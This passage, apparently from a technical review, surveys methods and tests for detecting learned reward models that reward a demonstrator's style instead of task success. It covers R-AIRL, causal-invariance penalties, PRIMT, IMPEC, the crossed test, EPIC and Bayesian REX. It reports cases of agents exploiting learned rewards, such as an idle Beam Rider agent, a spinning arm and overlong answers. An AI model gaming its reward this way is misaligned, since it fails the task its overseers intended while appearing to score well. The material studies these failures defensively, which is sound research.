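Matching answers accounts for nearly all of the agent's improvement, while the spoiled solutions mainly improved the reward model's ranking. From the top row to the bottom, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Training on the plain labels therefore made this reward model follow style more than correctness, and training on the new labels reversed that, at least for one model on one kind of problem.

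R-AIRL works only where answers are short enough to compare, which rules out tasks with no final answer, such as writing an email or building a Minecraft house. It also counts a solution as good if it reaches the right number by luck after two mistakes.

### Penalising habits that demonstrators don't share

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) changes the discriminator's loss and keeps the labels as they are. A feature that belongs to the task should be equally good at distinguishing the agent from anyone who does the task properly. Suppose two people demonstrate block lifting and both usually succeed, but only one of them taps the table first. The discriminator can use lifting to tell either person from the agent, but tapping helps only with the person who taps.

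To turn this into a penalty, multiply the discriminator's logit by a number w, which is normally 1, and write L_e(w) for the classification loss on the data from demonstrator e. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[L_e(1) + \lambda\left(\frac{dL_e}{dw}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when no small change of scale would lower the loss for that demonstrator. A discriminator that relies on tapping can't achieve this for both people, because the tapper's data favour a larger w and the other person's a smaller one. It can reduce the penalty by ignoring the tapping.

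The method needs data from varied sources. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest using several demonstrators or a store of the agent's behaviour from different stages of training. But varied demonstrators can still share irrelevant habits. If they all move the camera with a mouse, human-looking camera movement distinguishes every one of them from the agent, and the penalty treats that movement no differently from performance on the task.

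In a simple navigation test, the demonstrators headed for the same target through different intermediate points. The penalised version scored higher than the unpenalised one in 16 of 32 comparisons across different penalty strengths and training settings, so the results don't show the consistent benefit that Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe. On four simulated walking and running robots, the penalised version scored higher in all 16 comparisons. With one learning algorithm, for example, GAIL's score on the four-legged Ant rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrator's 4,304. But these robot tasks had no planted irrelevant habit, so the gain may come from regularisation in general.

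A follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), tested the reward more directly. Three groups of demonstrators took different routes to the same corner of a grid, with one route far more common than the others. The learned reward overfitted the recorded routes without the penalty but reflected all three with it. The researchers also learned rewards for simulated robots, then used those rewards to train new agents after changing the robots' mass, joints or grip on the floor. The penalised rewards generally produced better agents. But the right penalty strength varied by task, and the researchers reported the three best strengths for each, which someone without the true reward couldn't identify.

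Other changes can deal with some of the cues that demonstrators share. Żołna and colleagues' constraining sets can remove a gripper's colour as a cue. Refitting the reward can stop an agent from overdoing a cue it controls, as Wiliński and colleagues found with answer length.

### Changing only the decisive step

Another way to hold style constant is to compare an attempt with an altered copy of itself. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots. GPT-4o looks for the steps that made a preferred attempt better and slightly changes one of them, for example by making the gripper close late. It may smooth two or three steps on either side to keep the movement physically plausible. GPT-4o then compares the copy with the original, and the system keeps the copy only if GPT-4o rates it as worse.

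These pairs come with an extra loss. If r is the reward for a step of the original and r′ the reward for the same step of the copy, the extra loss is

$$\sum_{\text{edited steps}} \log\left(1+e^{\,r' - r}\right) \;+\; \sum_{\text{other steps}} (r - r')^2$$

The sum over edited steps pushes the original's reward above the copy's at those steps, and the sum over the other steps keeps the two rewards equal there.

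Both versions have the same lighting, gripper and habits of movement, so the reward model can't use these to predict the label. But it may learn to detect signs of the edit, such as an unnatural jerk if GPT-4o's changes leave one. R-AIRL carries a similar risk because it alters numbers randomly.

When Wang and colleagues removed either the edited copies or the extra loss, final success dropped considerably on two simulated tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. Across all eight tasks, the full system was competitive with one trained on labels from the true reward, and it did better on two. These results are indirect evidence about source labels. The team wanted the reward model to credit the right step, and GPT-4o also labelled the ordinary pairs, so the experiments did not test whether the reward model learns a demonstrator's style.

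Researchers have made similar edits to text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes something that matters in an answer and leaves irrelevant attributes unchanged. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the content of a preferred answer but neutralises its formatting, length or tone.

### Paying for judgement

People can also compare two attempts by the same agent, so that the label can't depend on whether a demonstrator or the agent produced the attempt. They may still prefer a graceful attempt that fails to a clumsy one that succeeds, but the label at least records their opinion of the behaviour.

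Judged labels can still produce a bad reward if an irrelevant feature accompanies success throughout the data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks to study this. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful attempts end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

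The IMPEC method chooses the recorded attempts whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, and asks the judge where each belongs in a ranked list. An attempt's place in the list then determines how it compares with all the others, without further questions. With 300 comparisons for the easier tasks and 600 for the harder ones, IMPEC had the best average score on five of the six tasks. In a separate set of 25 runs, it failed twice and ordinary preference learning failed six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC was with 300. Choosing pairs more cleverly wouldn't fix the demonstration-beats-agent rule, because the demonstration wins every comparison under that rule.

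A judge can also give a reason for each preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pairs each label with a short explanation, such as "the cube is larger". The method splits the reward model's representation of an attempt into a part that matches the explanation and a remainder, and trains the model to account for the preference using the matching part.

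One of their tests used background colour as something close to a source cue. They trained reward models on two pushing tasks. In one, the better attempts had a blue background and the worse ones a grey background, and in the other the colours were reversed. After the team swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model ranked only 37 percent of pairs correctly on one task and 23 percent on the other, so it was mostly following the background. A reward model trained with explanations ranked 79 and 90 percent correctly. In a different test, explanations for a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy from 54 to 78 percent. However, all the explanations were synthetic, and people's may be vaguer or wrong.

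The table compares what each change costs in human labels.

| Change | Human comparisons | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent against initial agent | None | Fine-tuning that passes on the task |
| R-AIRL | None | Final answers that a program can compare |
| Penalty across demonstrators | None | Demonstrators with different habits |
| PRIMT | None | Many queries to GPT-4o |
| IMPEC | 300 to 600 per task | A fairly accurate judge |
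| Labels with explanations | About 1,000 per task | Explanations for at least some pairs |
| Judging throughout Atari training | 6,800 per game | About nine hours of a person's time |

IMPEC's budget would take a person 24 to 48 minutes at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed for Atari. That is not long, but the grid worlds are much simpler than Atari. PRIMT's queries require money instead of time. Using a smaller version of GPT-4o cut the bill by 94 percent but lowered performance by 16 to 26 percent.

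A compromise is to train on source labels first and then use human judgement to correct the result, as Liu and colleagues did. However, the pairs that would correct it are hard to find. In the earlier example of success and a mannerism, the learned reward ranks the wrong clip higher only when a human-looking failure is compared with an odd-looking success. That happens in about 9 of every 1,000 random pairs of the agent's clips, so a judge who labelled 500 pairs would see it four or five times. The reward model also gives its wrong choice a probability of 96 percent, so a method that looks for uncertain pairs could miss these. Someone may have to pick out the odd-looking successes by hand.

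## Which tests reveal a reward that tracks style?

Accuracy on pairs kept out of training, the usual test of a reward model, can't reveal a reward that tracks style. The automatic labels always favour the demonstrator, so a reward that can identify the demonstrator every time gets every pair right, whatever it has learned about the task. A more useful test is to score successful and failed attempts from both the demonstrator and the agent, then compare how much the score depends on success with how much it depends on who made the attempt. Other tests need only a few spare recordings, and several work even when nobody can measure success.

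### Why held-out accuracy misleads

In the earlier invented example, the demonstrator succeeds 90 percent of the time and the agent 10 percent, and a human-looking mannerism appears in 99 percent of the demonstrator's clips and 5 percent of the agent's. If ties are broken by guessing, a reward that measured only success would match 90 percent of the labels, and one that measured only the mannerism would match 97 percent. An engineer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the wrong one. Once the agent also succeeds 90 percent of the time, the success reward matches only half the labels, while the mannerism reward still matches 97 percent. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the new pairs would also be labeled "demonstration beats agent".

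Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because when a discriminator is right half the time, the agent may have matched the demonstrator or the discriminator may have learned nothing. Fanconi and colleagues count a fall towards 50 percent as progress only if the agent also solves more problems.

### Spare recordings and segments without the task

One easy test is to score a few demonstrations that were left out of training. If they score much lower than the training demonstrations, the reward model has memorised details of particular recordings, as in the block-lifting study, where the discriminator classed 25 new demonstrations as agent behaviour. But this test misses any habit the demonstrator repeats every time. For example, new recordings of a person using a mouse contain the same uneven camera movement as the old ones, so they score just as well. Scoring recordings by someone with different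 habits or equipment would reveal some of these cues.

A more direct test for source cues adapts the constraining sets that Żołna and colleagues used in training. It uses segments in which nobody has started the task, such as the first half second of each episode, or random movements recorded in both the demonstrator's and the agent's settings. The tester scores them with the learned reward and counts how often a demonstrator's segment beats an agent's. Since these segments don't show how well anyone does the task, a reward that tracked only the task would score the demonstrator's segment higher about half the time. A result of 90 percent would mean that the reward depends on the layout, the lighting or some other cue in the scene, and so would a result of 10 percent, except that the cue would favour the agent.

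The test is worth running on both old and new demonstrations, because a memorised layout would raise the result only for the old ones, while a difference in gripper colour would raise it for both.

The tester can also train a new classifier to predict the source from the same segments. If the classifier succeeds and the reward shows no preference, the data contain a source cue that the reward doesn't use. Continually refitting the reward as the agent improves may cause it to start using the cue.

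Like the constraining sets, neither version detects habits that appear only during the task.

### Comparing the reward with success

If a person or a program can judge success, the tester can plot the learned reward against those judgements. Plotting each source separately is important. In the example above, with equal numbers of clips from the demonstrator and the agent, a reward that gives every demonstrator clip 1 and every agent clip 0 has a correlation of 0.8 with success, even though it gives successes and failures from the same source the same score.

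Plotting the learned reward and task performance during training can also show them diverging. In some R-AIRL runs, for example, the reward rose but the agent solved no more problems. Even a good plot covers only behaviour that has already occurred. It couldn't have revealed the spinning arm in Reacher beforehand, because none of the recorded attempts spun that fast.

Without a measure of success, the tester can still check whether the learned reward scores the agent above held-out demonstrations. This check exposed the length shortcut in PARED, where the frozen reward usually ranked the agent's overlong answers above GPT-5.1's. But an agent can also outscore a demonstrator by doing the task better, as the Atari agents did at Pong, so a high score is a reason to look at what the agent is doing. The check also works poorly with a refitted reward, since each update tends to lower the agent's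 scores again.

### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

An agent can do well when trained alongside a reward that is useless for training any other agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using a simulated maze where a small object has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways from data generated using a known true reward, then froze each learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. One of these methods was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL that aims to recover a reusable reward.

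The table gives average scores under the true reward, where closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Agent trained alongside it | Fresh agent | Fresh agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from true reward values | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, situations only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, situations and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

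The agents trained alongside the adversarial rewards did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable for the steps the original agents took, but not for the different steps a new agent takes while learning.

This test requires a full training run and someone to judge the result. If the agent fails, the test doesn't show that style was the cause. The maze experiment involved no human habits, and an adversarial reward can lose its information about the task just because the agent has matched the demonstrator. Poor training is another possible cause, unless the learned reward scores the failed agent higher than a successful one, as it did in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

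An agent can also succeed with a wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake until something blocks the way to A and the agent goes to C instead of B.

### Looking inside the reward model

A saliency map shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. Tien and colleagues used these maps and the range of speeds the agent reached to explain why the arm spun.

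Some reward models are simple enough for a person to read the weights directly. Wiliński and colleagues read theirs this way and found that it favoured long answers.

Both methods take little work and need no measure of success, but someone has to know which inputs should matter. Images are harder to interpret than named features. If a saliency map highlights the pixels around a gripper, the reward may depend on whether the gripper is holding a block or on the gripper's colour.

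### Measuring the distance to a true reward

When the true reward is known, researchers can compare a learned reward with it without training an agent. They can't just subtract one from the other, because two rewards with very different numbers can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Potential shaping doesn't change it either. This method assigns a value Φ to every situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on future rewards. The value added when the agent enters a situation is subtracted when it leaves.

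Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores both kinds of difference. It starts by converting each reward R to a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - M(s) + \gamma\left(M(s') - \bar{M}\right)$$

Here C is the converted reward, s the current situation, a the action and s′ the next situation. M(s) is the average reward for a step that starts in s, with the action and the next situation drawn at random, and M̄ is the average of M over randomly drawn situations. These averages cancel any shaping. For instance, raising Φ(s) lowers R(s,a,s′) and M(s) by the same amount, and the two changes cancel because the formula subtracts M(s).

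EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of steps, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{EPIC}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The next table shows how far each maze reward is from the true reward, measured on steps from a random agent, an expert agent, and a mixture of the two. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make this measure misleading. It equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

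| Reward | Random steps | Expert steps | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Adversarial, situations only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| Adversarial, situations and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 |

For the four learned rewards, EPIC correctly predicted which would train good agents. A fresh agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, but EPIC missed the fault in that reward when the steps came only from the random agent or only from the expert, because neither went near the distant spot often enough. EPIC could miss a reward for style in the same way. If every step came from the agent, a bonus for the demonstrator's lighting would never vary, so the EPIC distance would be the same with or without it. The steps should therefore come from both the agent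 and the demonstrator.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the learned reward, provided the steps used to compute it cover what the best agents for both rewards would do. *STARC* (2023), however, calls a distance sound only if it limits this loss as a share of the whole range of possible outcomes, and shows that neither EPIC nor similar distances are sound.

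EPIC also has practical problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's conversion combines situations at random, including ones that could never follow each other, so it uses learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines what happens when only a few of the possible steps are available.

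The main obstacle to using EPIC is that it requires a true reward, and anyone who has one can train the agent on it. EPIC is more useful for research, where a team could try a labelling rule on games with a known score, measure how far the resulting rewards are from that score, and decide whether to trust the rule elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues also suggest substituting a reward learned from a large set of human judgements for the true one. If the substitute is within 0.1 of the true reward, and the learned reward is within 0.2 of the substitute, the learned reward is at most 0.3 from the true one.

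They also propose comparing learned rewards with each other and putting more trust in large groups that agree. This would be risky with demonstration-beats-agent labels, since several reward models could agree because they learned the same mannerism.

### Checking many rewards at once

A limited set of comparisons is usually consistent with many different rewards. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to look for agents that exploit a learned reward. Its method, Bayesian REX, starts from ranked attempts, as T-REX does, but samples 200,000 rewards instead of fitting one. It more often draws rewards that explain the ranking well.

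Each sampled reward is a weighted sum of the same 64 learned features of the game screen. The total reward for an agent is therefore

$$V = w \cdot \Phi_{agent}$$

where w is the list of weights in one sampled reward and Φ_agent is the agent's average total for each feature. (This Φ has nothing to do with shaping.) Once the team has measured the agent's features, it can calculate the agent's total under all 200,000 rewards almost immediately.

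The method computes the average of these totals and their 5th percentile, which the agent exceeds under 95 percent of the sampled rewards. If an agent has a high average but a very low 5th percentile, the comparisons aren't enough to determine whether its behaviour is good.

| Game | Agent | Average | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
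| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops, and collects a little predicted reward at each step. Its average total is the highest of all the agents tested in that game, but its 5th percentile is by far the lowest.

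In Breakout, the bound misleadingly made an excellent agent look much riskier than one that never releases the ball. The best attempt in the ranking had scored only 32 points, so the ranking provided no evidence about hitting the upper layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues then added one game by each agent, with the excellent one at the top of the ranking and the idle one at the bottom. The 5th percentile changed to 289 for the excellent agent and −13.5 for the idle one. A low bound is therefore best used to choose which behaviour a person should look at next.

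Bayesian REX might detect a reward for style if the comparisons left it unclear whether success or a mannerism mattered. Some sampled rewards would then give a human-looking failure a high return and others would not, which would lower the 5th percentile of its predicted return. But if the mannerism is a better predictor than success of which trajectory is the demonstration, demonstration-beats-agent labels will favour rewards for the mannerism. Most of the sampled rewards could then give the failure a high return, and the 5th percentile would look safe.

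### The crossed test

The crossed test measures the effects of success and source separately. The tester averages the learned reward over clips of equal length in each of four groups. The scores below are invented.

| Group | Reward X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator succeeds | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Demonstrator fails | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Agent succeeds | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Agent fails | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Effect of success** | **3.9** | **1.2** |
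| **Effect of source** | **1.1** | **4.3** |

The effect of success is the gap between success and failure, averaged over the two sources. For reward X, this is

$$\frac{(6.0-2.0)+(4.8-1.0)}{2} = 3.9$$

The effect of source is the gap between demonstrator and agent, averaged over the two outcomes:

$$\frac{(6.0-4.8)+(2.0-1.0)}{2} = 1.1$$

Both rewards score a successful demonstrator well above a failing agent. Early in training, most pairs are of this kind, so the two rewards could have similar held-out accuracy. But reward Y depends mostly on whether the demonstrator or the agent produced the behavior, and it scores a failing demonstrator three times as high as a successful agent.

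The difference between the two effects always equals the agent's average reward for successes minus the demonstrator's average reward for failures. For reward X, 3.9 − 1.1 and 4.8 − 2.0 both equal 2.8. Someone with little time could therefore collect only those two groups. The other two help check whether success raises the reward equally for both sources. For example, success might raise the reward only when the movement looks human.

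A reward that scores the demonstrator's successes slightly higher than the agent's isn't necessarily faulty, because the demonstrator's successes may be quicker or cleaner. Matching the clips for quality would reduce this problem. If the reward is being refitted, the result applies only to the version tested.

The two most informative groups, failed demonstrations and successful agent runs, are often the hardest to find, because people tend to discard failed recordings and a new agent rarely succeeds. But a demonstrator can fail on purpose. Brown and colleagues recorded a person playing Beam Rider in four ways.

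| Human play | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 12.4 | 1,092 |
| Tries but plays badly | 10.7 | 396 |
| Moves and shoots but tries to miss | 8.4 | 176 |
| Doesn't shoot and seeks out enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0 |

The reward ranked the recordings correctly, even though the person trying to miss still moved as if playing. The recordings cover only the demonstrator's half of the crossed test, with one recording of each kind. The reward was also learned from ranked attempts, so the result provides little evidence about rewards learned from source labels.

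A tester can change one step of a written solution and leave the rest alone. Fanconi and colleagues took correct arithmetic solutions by a fine-tuned language model, altered one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. When the reward scored every token, this drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 percent of solutions, depending on the model, compared with about 12 percent by chance. The writing style was the same before and after the error, so it can't explain the drop. But R-AIRL trains its reward models on solutions with similar inserted errors, so they may be less sensitive to other kinds of mistakes.

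### Matched answers and paraphrases

Benchmarks for language-model rewards can have the same problem as the training labels. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalized RewardBench* that an earlier benchmark, RewardBench, made some of its pairs by taking the rejected answer from a smaller model. A reward could do well on such pairs by tracking the larger model's style.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in all 2,830 pairs. The preferred answer addresses what a particular user cares about, and the rejected one is written to avoid it. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.7 for general qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's needs.

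Using the same author doesn't guarantee the same style, because the two sets of instructions differed. The team therefore made three further checks.

The overlap check measures how many words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two answers in a pair had an average overlap of about 0.4. The preferred answers shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's criteria as the rejected ones did, which suggests that the answers differed mainly in content.

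Next, the team trained two simple classifiers to pick the preferred answer from style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as sentence length and punctuation. They were right 61 to 65 percent of the time, clearly above chance, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has no exploitable stylistic shortcut. On questions about arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier scored 65.0 percent, higher than many of the reward models the team tested. This doesn't prove that those reward models relied on style, since the classifier had trained on answers from the benchmark.

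The paraphrase check is more informative because it tests the rewards themselves. The team had another language model rewrite every answer with different words and sentence structures but the same meaning. The average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so their choices didn't depend much on the exact wording. However, the accuracies before paraphrasing differ from the benchmark's main results by up to 6.5 points, more than any change the check found. Rewriting may also leave an answer's length or layout much the same.

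The same check would work for a reward trained on demonstration-beats-agent labels. A single model could rewrite both the demonstrations and the agent's answers. If the reward scored the demonstration higher in 95 percent of the original pairs but only 60 percent of the rewritten ones, it probably depended heavily on wording. If it still favored the demonstrations after rewriting, the cause could be better content or a cue that rewriting didn't remove.

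### Which tests to run first

The table lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest to carry out. EPIC comes last because a true reward is rarely available, although the calculation can take seconds.

| Test | What it needs | Works without a measure of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent outscore held-out demonstrations? | A few spare demonstrations | Yes |
| Do new demonstrations score as well as old ones? | A few spare demonstrations | Yes |
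| Does the reward favour one source before the task begins? | Segments without the task | Yes |
| Does the preference survive paraphrasing? | A model to rewrite the answers | Yes |
| Which inputs does the reward depend on? | Someone who knows which inputs matter | Yes |
| Does the reward rise with success within each source? | Judged attempts | No |
| Crossed test | Judged successes and failures from both sources | No |
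| Bayesian REX | Thousands of sampled rewards | Yes |
| Fresh agent on the frozen reward | A full training run | No |
| EPIC | A known true reward or a trusted substitute | No |

The tests that don't need a measure of success can show that a reward depends on a clip's source, but they can't show that it measures the task, because a reward that gave every clip the same score would pass the first three.

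A person can recognise success by watching in many tasks that have no automatic measure, as the judges did for houses and waterfalls in the BASALT contest. A crossed test with four groups of 25 clips needs 100 such judgements. They would take about eight minutes at the speed Ibarz and colleagues assumed for Atari comparisons, plus the time to find the clips.
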